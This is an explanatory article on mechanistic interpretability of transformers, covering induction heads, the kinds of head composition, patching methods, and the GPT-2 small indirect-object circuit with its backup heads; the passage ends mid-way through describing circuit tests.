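# Hierarchical Circuits in Language Models: From Induction Heads to Function Induction, Factual Recall and Multi-Step Reasoning

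## The idea that small circuits combine into larger ones

A language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. Training sets the billions of numbers used in this computation, and nobody can tell just by looking at them how the model arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work this out. It usually studies circuits, which are small parts of a model's computation (some components and the connections between them) that cause particular behaviours.

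Researchers understand a few small circuits well. The most familiar has two components that continue repeated patterns. Once "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text, they raise the probability of "Potter" the next time "Harry" comes up. Some propose that such circuits are also parts of larger ones, which infer a rule from examples, recall facts or answer questions in several steps. If so, researchers who take apart a large model will keep finding familiar parts; otherwise, they may have to investigate each ability separately. To judge the proposal, a reader needs to know what the parts are, how one can feed another, and what the standard experiments can establish.

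### Inside a transformer

Almost all of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture of nearly every large language model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described transformers in a form that later circuit research has largely adopted. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out some rescaling, a layer changes the stream $h$ in two steps:

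$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

Both steps are additions, so whatever a component writes stays in the residual stream unless a later component adds its negative. A component can therefore directly read what another wrote many layers earlier.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. Its query-key part determines which positions the head copies from. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position so far, and the better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. The output-value part separately determines what the head copies from each position and how it writes that into the residual stream. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ depends on $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, and the head writes $W_{OV}\,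 x_j$ in proportion to that attention. The model learns both $W$ matrices during training.

A single head is imprecise because where it attends does not depend on what it will predict. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

The MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately. It expands the vector into a much larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each and projects the result back. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and much research links them to stored facts. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model computes its probabilities from these scores. Circuit experiments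 mostly measure changes in logits, for example in how far the score of "Rome" exceeds that of "Paris".

Heads and MLP layers are the parts of the model itself, but researchers often prefer to talk about features, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for recognisable concepts. Many neurons carry more than one concept. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, that connection stands for 25 possible relations.

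The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions by letting features share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the layers before the midpoint of a 50-layer transformer contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so dimensions are scarce. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such neurons can also arise for other reasons and that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

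### Three ways for one head to feed another

An attention head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream may have thousands, so two heads in the same model can operate without affecting each other. When a later head reads what an earlier one wrote, the information can enter through the later head's keys, queries or values.

In key composition, an earlier head's output changes the keys that a later head matches against. For example, if the earlier head writes at each position which token came just before, the later head can match the position after "Harry" and attend to "Potter", which is how induction heads work.

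Query composition changes what the later head searches for. In the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", an earlier head can write at the last position that "John" has already appeared twice. A later head that builds its query from this information will attend to "Mary" rather than "John". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, contains an arrangement of this kind.

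Value composition changes what the later head copies. If two heads in successive layers each copy from the previous position, the second copies what the first fetched, so the information moves two positions. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it behaves like a single head with its own attention pattern and copying matrix. They suggest that heads could combine in this way to attend to the subject of the previous clause, for example. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of triples with the cube, so many hierarchical circuits are possible in principle.

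How much of it a model uses is a matter for measurement. For key composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, Elhage and colleagues compute

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert\;\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert}$$

and subtract the value that random matrices of the same shape would give. The double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. A high score means that the later head's keys draw on the dimensions the earlier head writes to. Similar formulas cover queries and values. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, they found significant composition only through keys, and only from one first-layer head to some of the second-layer heads. A software bug distorted their original diagram of these scores, which they later corrected. A separate test supports the part about values: when they froze all the attention patterns and removed the paths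 that run through two heads, the model's predictions hardly got worse. So the first model in which anyone looked closely at composition used very little of it, though it used that little to good effect.

### What the standard experiments can show

Weights show which connections are possible. To find out which ones matter for a behaviour, researchers interfere with a running model.

Researchers ablate a component by setting its contribution to zero or to its average value, then checking whether the model's behaviour suffers. If it does, the model needed something the component supplied, but the test does not show what. The component may contribute to the sentence being in English, for example, and not to the fact under study. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also notes the objection that zeros and averages put a model into states it would never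 reach by itself, so the damage may partly be an artefact of the method.

Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an internal activation, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap matters. Inserting an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the original activation is necessary for the answer, while inserting a normal activation into an altered run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer.

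These tests can disagree. If a behaviour needs both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, so A looks irrelevant. A also looks irrelevant when either one is enough, because disrupting A alone does no harm. This second case is common in practice, because some models have backup heads that take over when the main head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses whatever "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" have in common, such as the machinery for answering with a place.

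Path patching intervenes on a single connection between components. Ordinary patching of component A affects everything downstream, so it cannot show whether A acts on the output only through B, or acts directly while B strengthens or dampens the signal. Patching one path at a time can distinguish these cases, but it requires more computation because a model has far more paths than components. As with ordinary patching, the results may not hold for prompts that were not tested.

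The logit lens shows which tokens a model would rank highest if it stopped at an intermediate layer, without changing the model's computation. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at that layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2. The method is a quick way to see at which layer an answer forms, but it cannot show that later layers use the tokens it shows, and it relies on middle layers storing information in the same format as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method gives no plausible predictions for two other model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes a learned correction for each layer.

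Even a circuit that passes several of these tests rarely explains a behaviour completely. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variation.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea began with image models. Olah and colleagues traced how simple features combine into complex ones in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Curve detectors feed circle detectors. Detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue feed a dog-head detector, and wheel and window detectors feed a car detector. Based on this work, they made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks".

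Elhage and colleagues applied the programme to language models a year later. They reported that large models, like their two-layer model, form many induction heads through key composition with an earlier head that tracks the previous token. Later authors have often treated induction as a component of something larger, though usually tentatively. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests that circuits with induction heads may be a building block for more advanced learning from a prompt. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues describe heads in early layers that turn tokens into abstract variables, and heads in intermediate layers that then perform induction over those variables.

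The proposal has three levels. Low-level circuits, such as induction circuits, copy and match tokens. Mid-level circuits take a task or function, such as "give the opposite" or "add one", from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new case. High-level circuits recall facts and reason in several steps. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such levels most explicitly. It proposes "stratification", meaning that simpler skills sit in shallower layers, and "inclusiveness", meaning that complex skills build on simpler ones. It tests both in GPT-2 small on three skills: tracking the previous token, induction, and learning from demonstrations in the prompt.

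Their results suggest that the circuits are stratified by layer, though not cleanly. The components that matter most for tracking the previous token are mainly in the first three of the model's twelve layers, and those for induction are mainly in the first seven, but both lists also include two components in the last layer. The hierarchy they describe also stops at learning from demonstrations. Extending it to factual recall is a further step, because a prompt like "The Colosseum is in" contains no repeated pattern for an induction head to continue.

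### Four things "composing" can mean

Much of the disagreement about the proposal comes from using one word for four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that one component uses another's output. A high composition score makes this plausible, and path patching can confirm it on actual prompts. This doesn't establish a hierarchy of circuits, because one head may pass information to another without either belonging to a circuit known from elsewhere.

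Containment is the claim that a smaller circuit is a working part of a larger one. To establish it, a researcher has to find the same heads and connections in both circuits, show that they do the same job in both, and show that disabling them breaks the larger circuit's behaviour in the way expected from that job. Shared heads alone are not enough evidence, because one head can do different things on different prompts.

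Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether one circuit contains another, but their results depend heavily on the method. With a standard search algorithm, 19% of the connections in GPT-2 small's induction circuit also appear in its previous-token circuit. The figure rises to 74% after they filter out paths that respond to other aspects of the text. As a check, they looked at a number-comparison task ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15…"), which should need the previous token but not induction. As expected, it shares 68% of its connections with the previous-token circuit and 13% with the induction circuit. However, the 74% is the share of the induction circuit that lies inside the previous-token circuit. Showing that the induction circuit contains the smaller previous-token circuit would require measuring how much of the previous-token circuit appears in the induction circuit.

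Their removal test is also less decisive than it first appears, because the reduced model is fragile whichever paths are removed. Deleting the 325 previous-token paths cut accuracy on induction examples from 100% to 8%, but deleting 500 random paths also cut it to 29%. Low overlap would not settle the question either, because search algorithms can return different sets of connections for the same behaviour.

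Resemblance is the claim that two circuits have the same wiring pattern but consist of different components. The evidence for it is that each part of one circuit has a counterpart in the other that responds in the same way to the same intervention. For example, *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) splits a circuit for simple logic problems into four sub-circuits and finds analogous but not identical ones in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. Separately trained models share no components, so comparing them can only show resemblance. Resemblance within one model is compatible with containment but does not imply it, because training may produce the same good design twice.

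Development is the claim that a later circuit grows out of an earlier one during training. To test it, researchers need copies of the model saved at many points in training, not just the finished model. The order in which circuits appear is not enough evidence, since two circuits may arise one after the other for unrelated reasons. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes work that follows the induction circuit through training, partly by measuring key composition between its heads as it forms. Interventions provide stronger evidence. If holding back the earlier circuit delays or prevents the later one, the first probably contributes to the second. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment of this type, in which researchers fixed parts of the computation during training and traced the sudden appearance of induction to three interacting sub-circuits.

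### Which models the evidence comes from

The experiments mostly use small models whose weights anyone can download. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters (the numbers set during training), is still the standard test subject seven years after its release. Other studies use open models from 2023 and 2024 with roughly two to nine billion parameters. Gemma-2-27B, used in the logic study, is among the largest models studied in detail at the circuit level, yet it has less than a sixth as many parameters as GPT-3, released in 2020. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) cites mixed results from circuit analysis in models the size of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, and a finding that circuits in larger models are denser and harder to isolate.

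For the most part, only the companies that own commercial models can study them. Anthropic has traced individual answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that influenced one another on a single prompt. Barez and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens, a newer method related to the logit lens, which estimates how an internal state will affect later output. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), the Jacobian lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

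The strongest models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are more than a year newer than that and more than two years newer than the Gemma models. Their sizes are not public, so an exact ratio cannot be calculated, but the detailed evidence on hierarchical circuits comes from much older and far less capable models.

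## Induction heads: two attention heads that copy a repeated pattern

The induction circuit, at the lowest level of the proposed hierarchy, consists of two attention heads in different layers. The head in the later layer, called the induction head, uses information from the head in the earlier layer to find a previous occurrence of the current token, then copies the token that followed it.

### How the copying works

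Given the sequence A B C D E F G A, where each letter stands for a token, the model has to predict the ninth token. The circuit raises the probability of B in three steps.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes down which token it found there. The second position, which holds B, now also carries a tag meaning "the token before this one was A".
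2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at the last position from the current token, A. It computes its keys from the tags, which is key composition. Only the tag at the second position matches the query. The first position does hold an A, but it has no tag for A, so it gets little attention.
3. The output-value part of the induction head copies B from the second position and raises B's logit at the last one.

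How cleanly this works depends on the match scores. A position's share of the attention is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials over all positions. If the matching position scores 5 and the other seven score 0, its share is

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+7}=\frac{148.4}{155.4}\approx 0.955$$

The head then copies almost only B. In a text of 100 positions, the same score gives $148.4/(148.4+99)\approx 0.60$, and the remaining 40% of what the head copies is a mixture of 99 other tokens. Longer texts therefore need a higher match score, which here would have to be about 7.6 to get back to 0.955.

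These steps work for any tokens A and B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that is shown to the model twice. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of whatever it attends to. The tokens are random so that the model can't rely on phrases it has memorised.

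Induction heads are defined by their behaviour, so they could find their target in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second method in GPT-2. In this method, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position instead of its identity. The induction head shifts that position forward by one in its query and attends to the token there. This method uses query composition and only works in models that write position information into the residual stream, which GPT-2 does but the other models in their study do not.

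### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied how much of in-context learning comes from induction heads. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting better as it reads more of a text. They measured it as the drop in loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) between the 50th and the 500th token, and tracked it during the training of 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters.

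In every model with more than one layer, the ability appeared abruptly. The drop was below 0.15 early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A drop of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window. The one-layer model formed no induction heads and gained little of the ability.

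The models' mistakes changed too. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and a copying mechanism would predict it again.

The timing could also mean that the models learned at that point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility and ran two kinds of intervention.

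The first changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at a position with the key at the position before:

$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. The change supplies the information about the previous token that a previous-token head would otherwise have to provide. With it, one-layer models learned in context, which they had not done before, and deeper models did so earlier. This is good evidence that the lack of this information had limited in-context learning, at least in small models.

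The second intervention was to ablate the induction heads. In small models without MLP layers, this removed almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLP layers, the heads clearly contributed, but their share was harder to establish because attention and MLP layers can produce in-context learning jointly. For the large models, there were no ablations and only about 15 snapshots of training. The claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models rests on timing and on similarity to the small models, and the paper rates this evidence as correlational.

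The answer also depends on what counts as in-context learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares ablations in three models, one standard and two that grow or reuse their layers. Removing induction heads hurt the loss measure more than removing function vector heads, which carry the task, and the damage grew with distance into the text. But removing function vector heads did more damage when the models had to pick up a task from a few examples.

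### Three parts that the model has to learn together

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) investigated why the change is so sudden. The study trained a two-layer model without MLP layers on an artificial task. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a randomly chosen label, and then repeated one of the characters. The model had to give the repeated character's label. For a long time it guessed between the two labels in the sequence, and then its accuracy jumped from about 50% to 99.99%.

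To find the cause, they held parts of the computation at their ideal values throughout training, so that the model only had to learn the rest. This isolated three subcircuits:

- attending to the previous token and copying it forward;
- matching the query to the right key;
- copying the label to the output.

When the model had to learn only the copying, it improved smoothly from the start, and the same was nearly true when it had to learn only the matching. The plateau and the jump came back when it had to learn several parts at once.

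A simple calculation shows why. Suppose success depends on the product $abc$ of three quantities that all start close to zero. The benefit of a small increase in $a$ is proportional to $bc$, which is also close to zero, and the same holds for $b$ and $c$. All three therefore grow very slowly at first, then quickly once they are large enough to speed up one another's growth.

The division between matching and copying also explained why the whole circuit formed later when there were more kinds of character or more labels. Adding kinds of character slowed only the matching, and adding labels slowed only the copying. The importance of copying was a new result, since earlier accounts had concentrated on matching.

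The smallest version of the circuit has two heads, but the trained model had several induction heads whose effects added up. It reached about 98% accuracy either with only the strongest induction head or with all of them except that one. Three previous-token heads fed the induction heads, without fixed pairings between the two groups. Removing heads one at a time would have made nearly all of them look unimportant.

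This was a tiny model trained on images and labels. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with saved training snapshots, in sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point. One test was to complete a repeated run of digits, and another was to finish a word that had already appeared in the text.

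Runs abruptly learned to repeat the digits, but at different and unpredictable times, so a smooth average over many runs can hide the sudden change in each. Larger models learned this earlier on average. Some runs of the smallest models never did, whereas all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the snapshot just after the change and inserted them into the snapshot just before it. This restored most of the ability, but only when the heads included both a previous-token head and a copying head. Since they transferred only the attention patterns, the earlier snapshot must already have been able to pass on much of the information from the attended tokens. In these models, learning where to attend seems to have been the slow part. However, they selected the heads by their effect on the same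 prompt, which makes a good recovery more likely, and they did not test models above 410 million parameters.

The training data do not seem to trigger the formation of induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces these heads back to the texts that contributed most to forming them, and finds such texts spread evenly over training. Masking 95% of the training samples in the critical window did not stop induction from developing.

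### Removing the heads from larger models

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) ran ablations at a larger scale than Olsson and colleagues could. The test used 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each with one pair A B somewhere in the middle and a second A at the end. Xu selected the heads that attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as they would if attention were spread evenly, and removed them as a group. As a control, Xu removed the same number of other heads from the same layers. The abstract reports that a circuit of three to six heads is necessary in every model tested, but in the results the circuit for Pythia 410M has 11 heads.

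The table shows how often three models gave the right token. OLMoE has seven billion parameters but uses only about one billion for each token.

| Model | Intact | Without induction heads | Without random heads | Without previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% (3 heads) | 4.40% | 0.00% (8 heads) |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% (3 heads) | 2.20% | 0.00% (9 heads) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% (4 heads) | 1.30% | 0.30% (8 heads) |

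The contrast between removing induction heads and removing random heads is clear in the first two models. It is weaker in OLMoE, where removing random heads also eliminated most of the ability. But even the intact models hardly ever answer correctly on this test. OLMo fell from 20 correct answers in 2,000 to one when its induction heads were removed. The controls can also be erratic. When Xu removed larger random sets of heads from Pythia 1B, accuracy ranged from under 1% to 36%, and Xu found no explanation. Results on ordinary text are firmer evidence. In OLMoE, removing the four induction heads hurt the prediction of repeated tokens 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

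The last column shows that removing the previous-token heads nearly abolishes induction, even though none of them is among the induction heads in Pythia 1B. So even at the lowest level of the hierarchy, a circuit of a few heads contains a smaller part that it needs in order to work, as the mechanism predicts. However, Xu lists the same control figures for this test as for the induction heads, although the previous-token sets are two to three times as large. Removing a larger random set might have done more damage.

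The connections that form induction circuits can be found from a model's weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) calculated composition scores for every possible connection in seven models, without choosing a behaviour in advance. The strongest connections between heads included the known induction circuits. Wang also used the scores to identify two directions in the residual stream that matter especially for induction. Deleting them removed 82–96% of induction ability in six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The residual stream has 768 dimensions even in GPT-2 small, so the heads appear to communicate through a very small part of it.

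The heads that perform induction can change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed the three models in the table and found induction heads within the first 0.3–2% of training. Of all the heads that belonged to the circuit either then or at the end of training, only about a third belonged to it at both times. Some of the heads that dropped out had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. Removing these still damaged induction, so a search for heads with the standard induction attention pattern misses part of the circuit. A larger circuit could also depend on induction throughout training even as the heads that perform it change.

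### When a token has had several successors

The basic mechanism doesn't distinguish between different continuations of the same token. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a head that attends to tokens preceded by "San" matches "Antonio" and "Francisco" equally well.

One remedy is to match more than one preceding token. According to *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), some induction heads that look redundant differ in whether they match long or short stretches of text.

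In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested models on sequences where the same token can be followed by different tokens. They arranged a few tokens into chunks with different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a", and repeated the chunks in random order. The token "c" is followed by "a" in the first chunk and by "b" in the second, so a model has to identify the current chunk to predict the next token. In some sequences, the chunks also formed larger repeating chunks.

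Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, all learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. Induction heads in earlier layers kept attending to any successor of the current token, while several in later layers increasingly attended to the successor from the right kind of chunk as the sequence went on. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the same difference on 32 test cases in ordinary English. After a remark about the Alamo, a late head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early head divided its attention about equally.

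When Saanum and colleagues removed all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of random heads had little effect. Because they removed both groups of induction heads together, the result does not show how much the adaptive ones contribute on their own.

The information that the late heads receive changes over the prompt. Saanum and colleagues found other heads, which they called context-matching heads, whose output indicates whether the current chunk is the same as the one before. One of them, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, attends to the previous token. After they removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended to successors of the current token, but had almost no preference for the right ones.

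The textbook mechanism would have predicted more damage, since an induction head needs a previous-token head to find a token's successor. Perhaps other previous-token heads still marked each token with the one before it. To explain the lost preference, Saanum and colleagues propose that these heads form a chain, each passing on what an earlier one fetched, so that information travels more than one position. This would be value composition, which the first two-layer models barely used. If so, the same kind of head serves both the simple circuit and the more capable version built on it.

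### What counts as a match

In larger models, induction heads can also match tokens that are not identical. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that copies repeated random tokens and also attends to the corresponding word in a translation. They could not explain how it works because they had no way to reverse-engineer large models with MLP layers.

Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later examined such heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt". Both steps of the circuit appear. One set of heads carries information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activates a feature for "the last token was Aunt". Another set attends from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally" and copies the name.

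These heads respond to meaning as well as order. The first set matches first names with the titles that precede them. The second matches names in general, especially those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, Claude stopped answering "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, partly because other heads took over.

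*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the model's induction heads over a broad range of text. Those in early layers mostly copy literally. Those in middle layers match words across languages, opposites, or items in the same place in two lists. One head responds to rhyme. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". Its query represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the matching key represents a line break after an "ee" sound. Its output-value part then copies the line break as a literal induction head would, so only the matching is more abstract in this head.

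## Induction heads inside a larger circuit: naming the recipient in a sentence

In ordinary induction, a head raises the probability of the token it attends to. GPT-2 small also uses induction heads in a larger circuit, where they help produce an answer that they don't attend to. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), using unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so they called the task indirect object identification.

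On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's, averaged 3.56, so the right name was typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. According to Wang and colleagues, the model does this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, and they sorted those 26 into seven classes.

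| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | final "to" | varies |

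### How the signal travels

At the second "John", the model detects the repetition in two ways. Duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads use their usual mechanism and attend to "went", which previous-token heads have marked as the token that follows "John".

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence. They attend from "to" back to the second "John" and copy what the earlier heads wrote there. The name-mover heads build their queries from the copied information, so they attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

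Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. They took one head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names, none repeated, and inserted it along a single path. They found the name movers by patching paths to the output, then the S-inhibition heads by patching paths to the name movers' queries, and kept tracing backwards from there. When they patched the paths from all four S-inhibition heads to those queries, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

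Unlike the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the circuit relies on all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads change the induction heads' keys, induction and duplicate-token heads change the values that S-inhibition heads copy, and S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, checked these connections without intervening on the model. They calculated how much each earlier head contributed to the queries, keys and values of later heads on 100 prompts. All three connections ranked near the top for the expected one of these inputs. S-inhibition heads, for example, typically ranked first among contributors to the name movers' queries but tenth among contributors to their keys. The ranking excludes first-layer heads, which contribute heavily on any text. A large contribution doesn't prove that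 a head is necessary, but path patching does measure necessity, and it found the same connections.

The account also predicts more errors when both names occur twice, because repetition no longer distinguishes them. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect.

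### A pointer instead of a copy

Since the induction heads attend to "went", they cannot be copying "Mary". To find out what they supply, Wang and colleagues first looked at the S-inhibition heads, which turned out to carry two signals. A token signal carries which name occurred twice, and a position signal carries where it first occurred. To separate the two, they inserted S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. A simple sum described the results, with an average error of 7% of the normal score:

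$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{tok}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 if the signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the signal carries an unrelated name. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal. When the position signal was reversed and the token signal was correct, the model predicted "John" over the other name.

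Next they patched the induction and duplicate-token heads together. Inserting a wrong position signal here did at least 88% as much damage as inserting it at the S-inhibition heads. Inserting outputs from a sentence with different names in the same positions did less than 8% as much. So these heads signal the position of the first "John" and almost nothing about which name is there. Because the experiment patched both classes at once, it doesn't show how much of this signal comes from the induction heads alone.

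*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* found that the pointer mainly encodes whether the repeated name first stood before or after "and". Wang and colleagues had expected it to encode mainly the distance between the two mentions of John. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, revealed three features that mark the name's position relative to "and". The paper tested this by replacing the attention outputs at the second "John" in the two layers that contain the induction heads. Outputs from sentences with other names, and with filler text that changed every position and distance, preserved 93% of the logit difference as long as the repeated name first stood on the same side of "and". Outputs from sentences that differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and" preserved 43%. Induction heads are well placed to pick up this information because the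 token after the first "John" is "and" in "John and Mary went" but "went" in "Mary and John went".

### Heads that take over

To check that they had found every head that copies the answer, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had started copying the answer. The researchers labelled the eight with the largest effects backup name-mover heads. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers in the intact model. Two others copy both names equally, and the remaining two favour "John". The number of backup heads is somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on a cut-off the researchers chose.

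*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) again measured how backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

Some of the compensation comes instead from the two negative name-mover heads, which normally lower the score of "Mary". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of these heads does on ordinary text. If earlier layers already predict a token that has appeared before, the head attends to that token and lowers its score, which corrects for overconfident copying. In this circuit, removing the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress, so they stop lowering the score of "Mary". This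 accounts for 39% of the compensation. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads arise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout is unlikely to explain all of the compensation.

Because of the backup heads, ablation alone would have made the three name mover heads look unimportant. The circuit also had to include the eight backups, which contribute little until other heads are ablated.

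### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three tests. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the whole model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit alone. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names, and left the MLP layers running.

Faithfulness requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The circuit scored 3.10 against the model's 3.56, or 87%.

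Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

$$\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert$$

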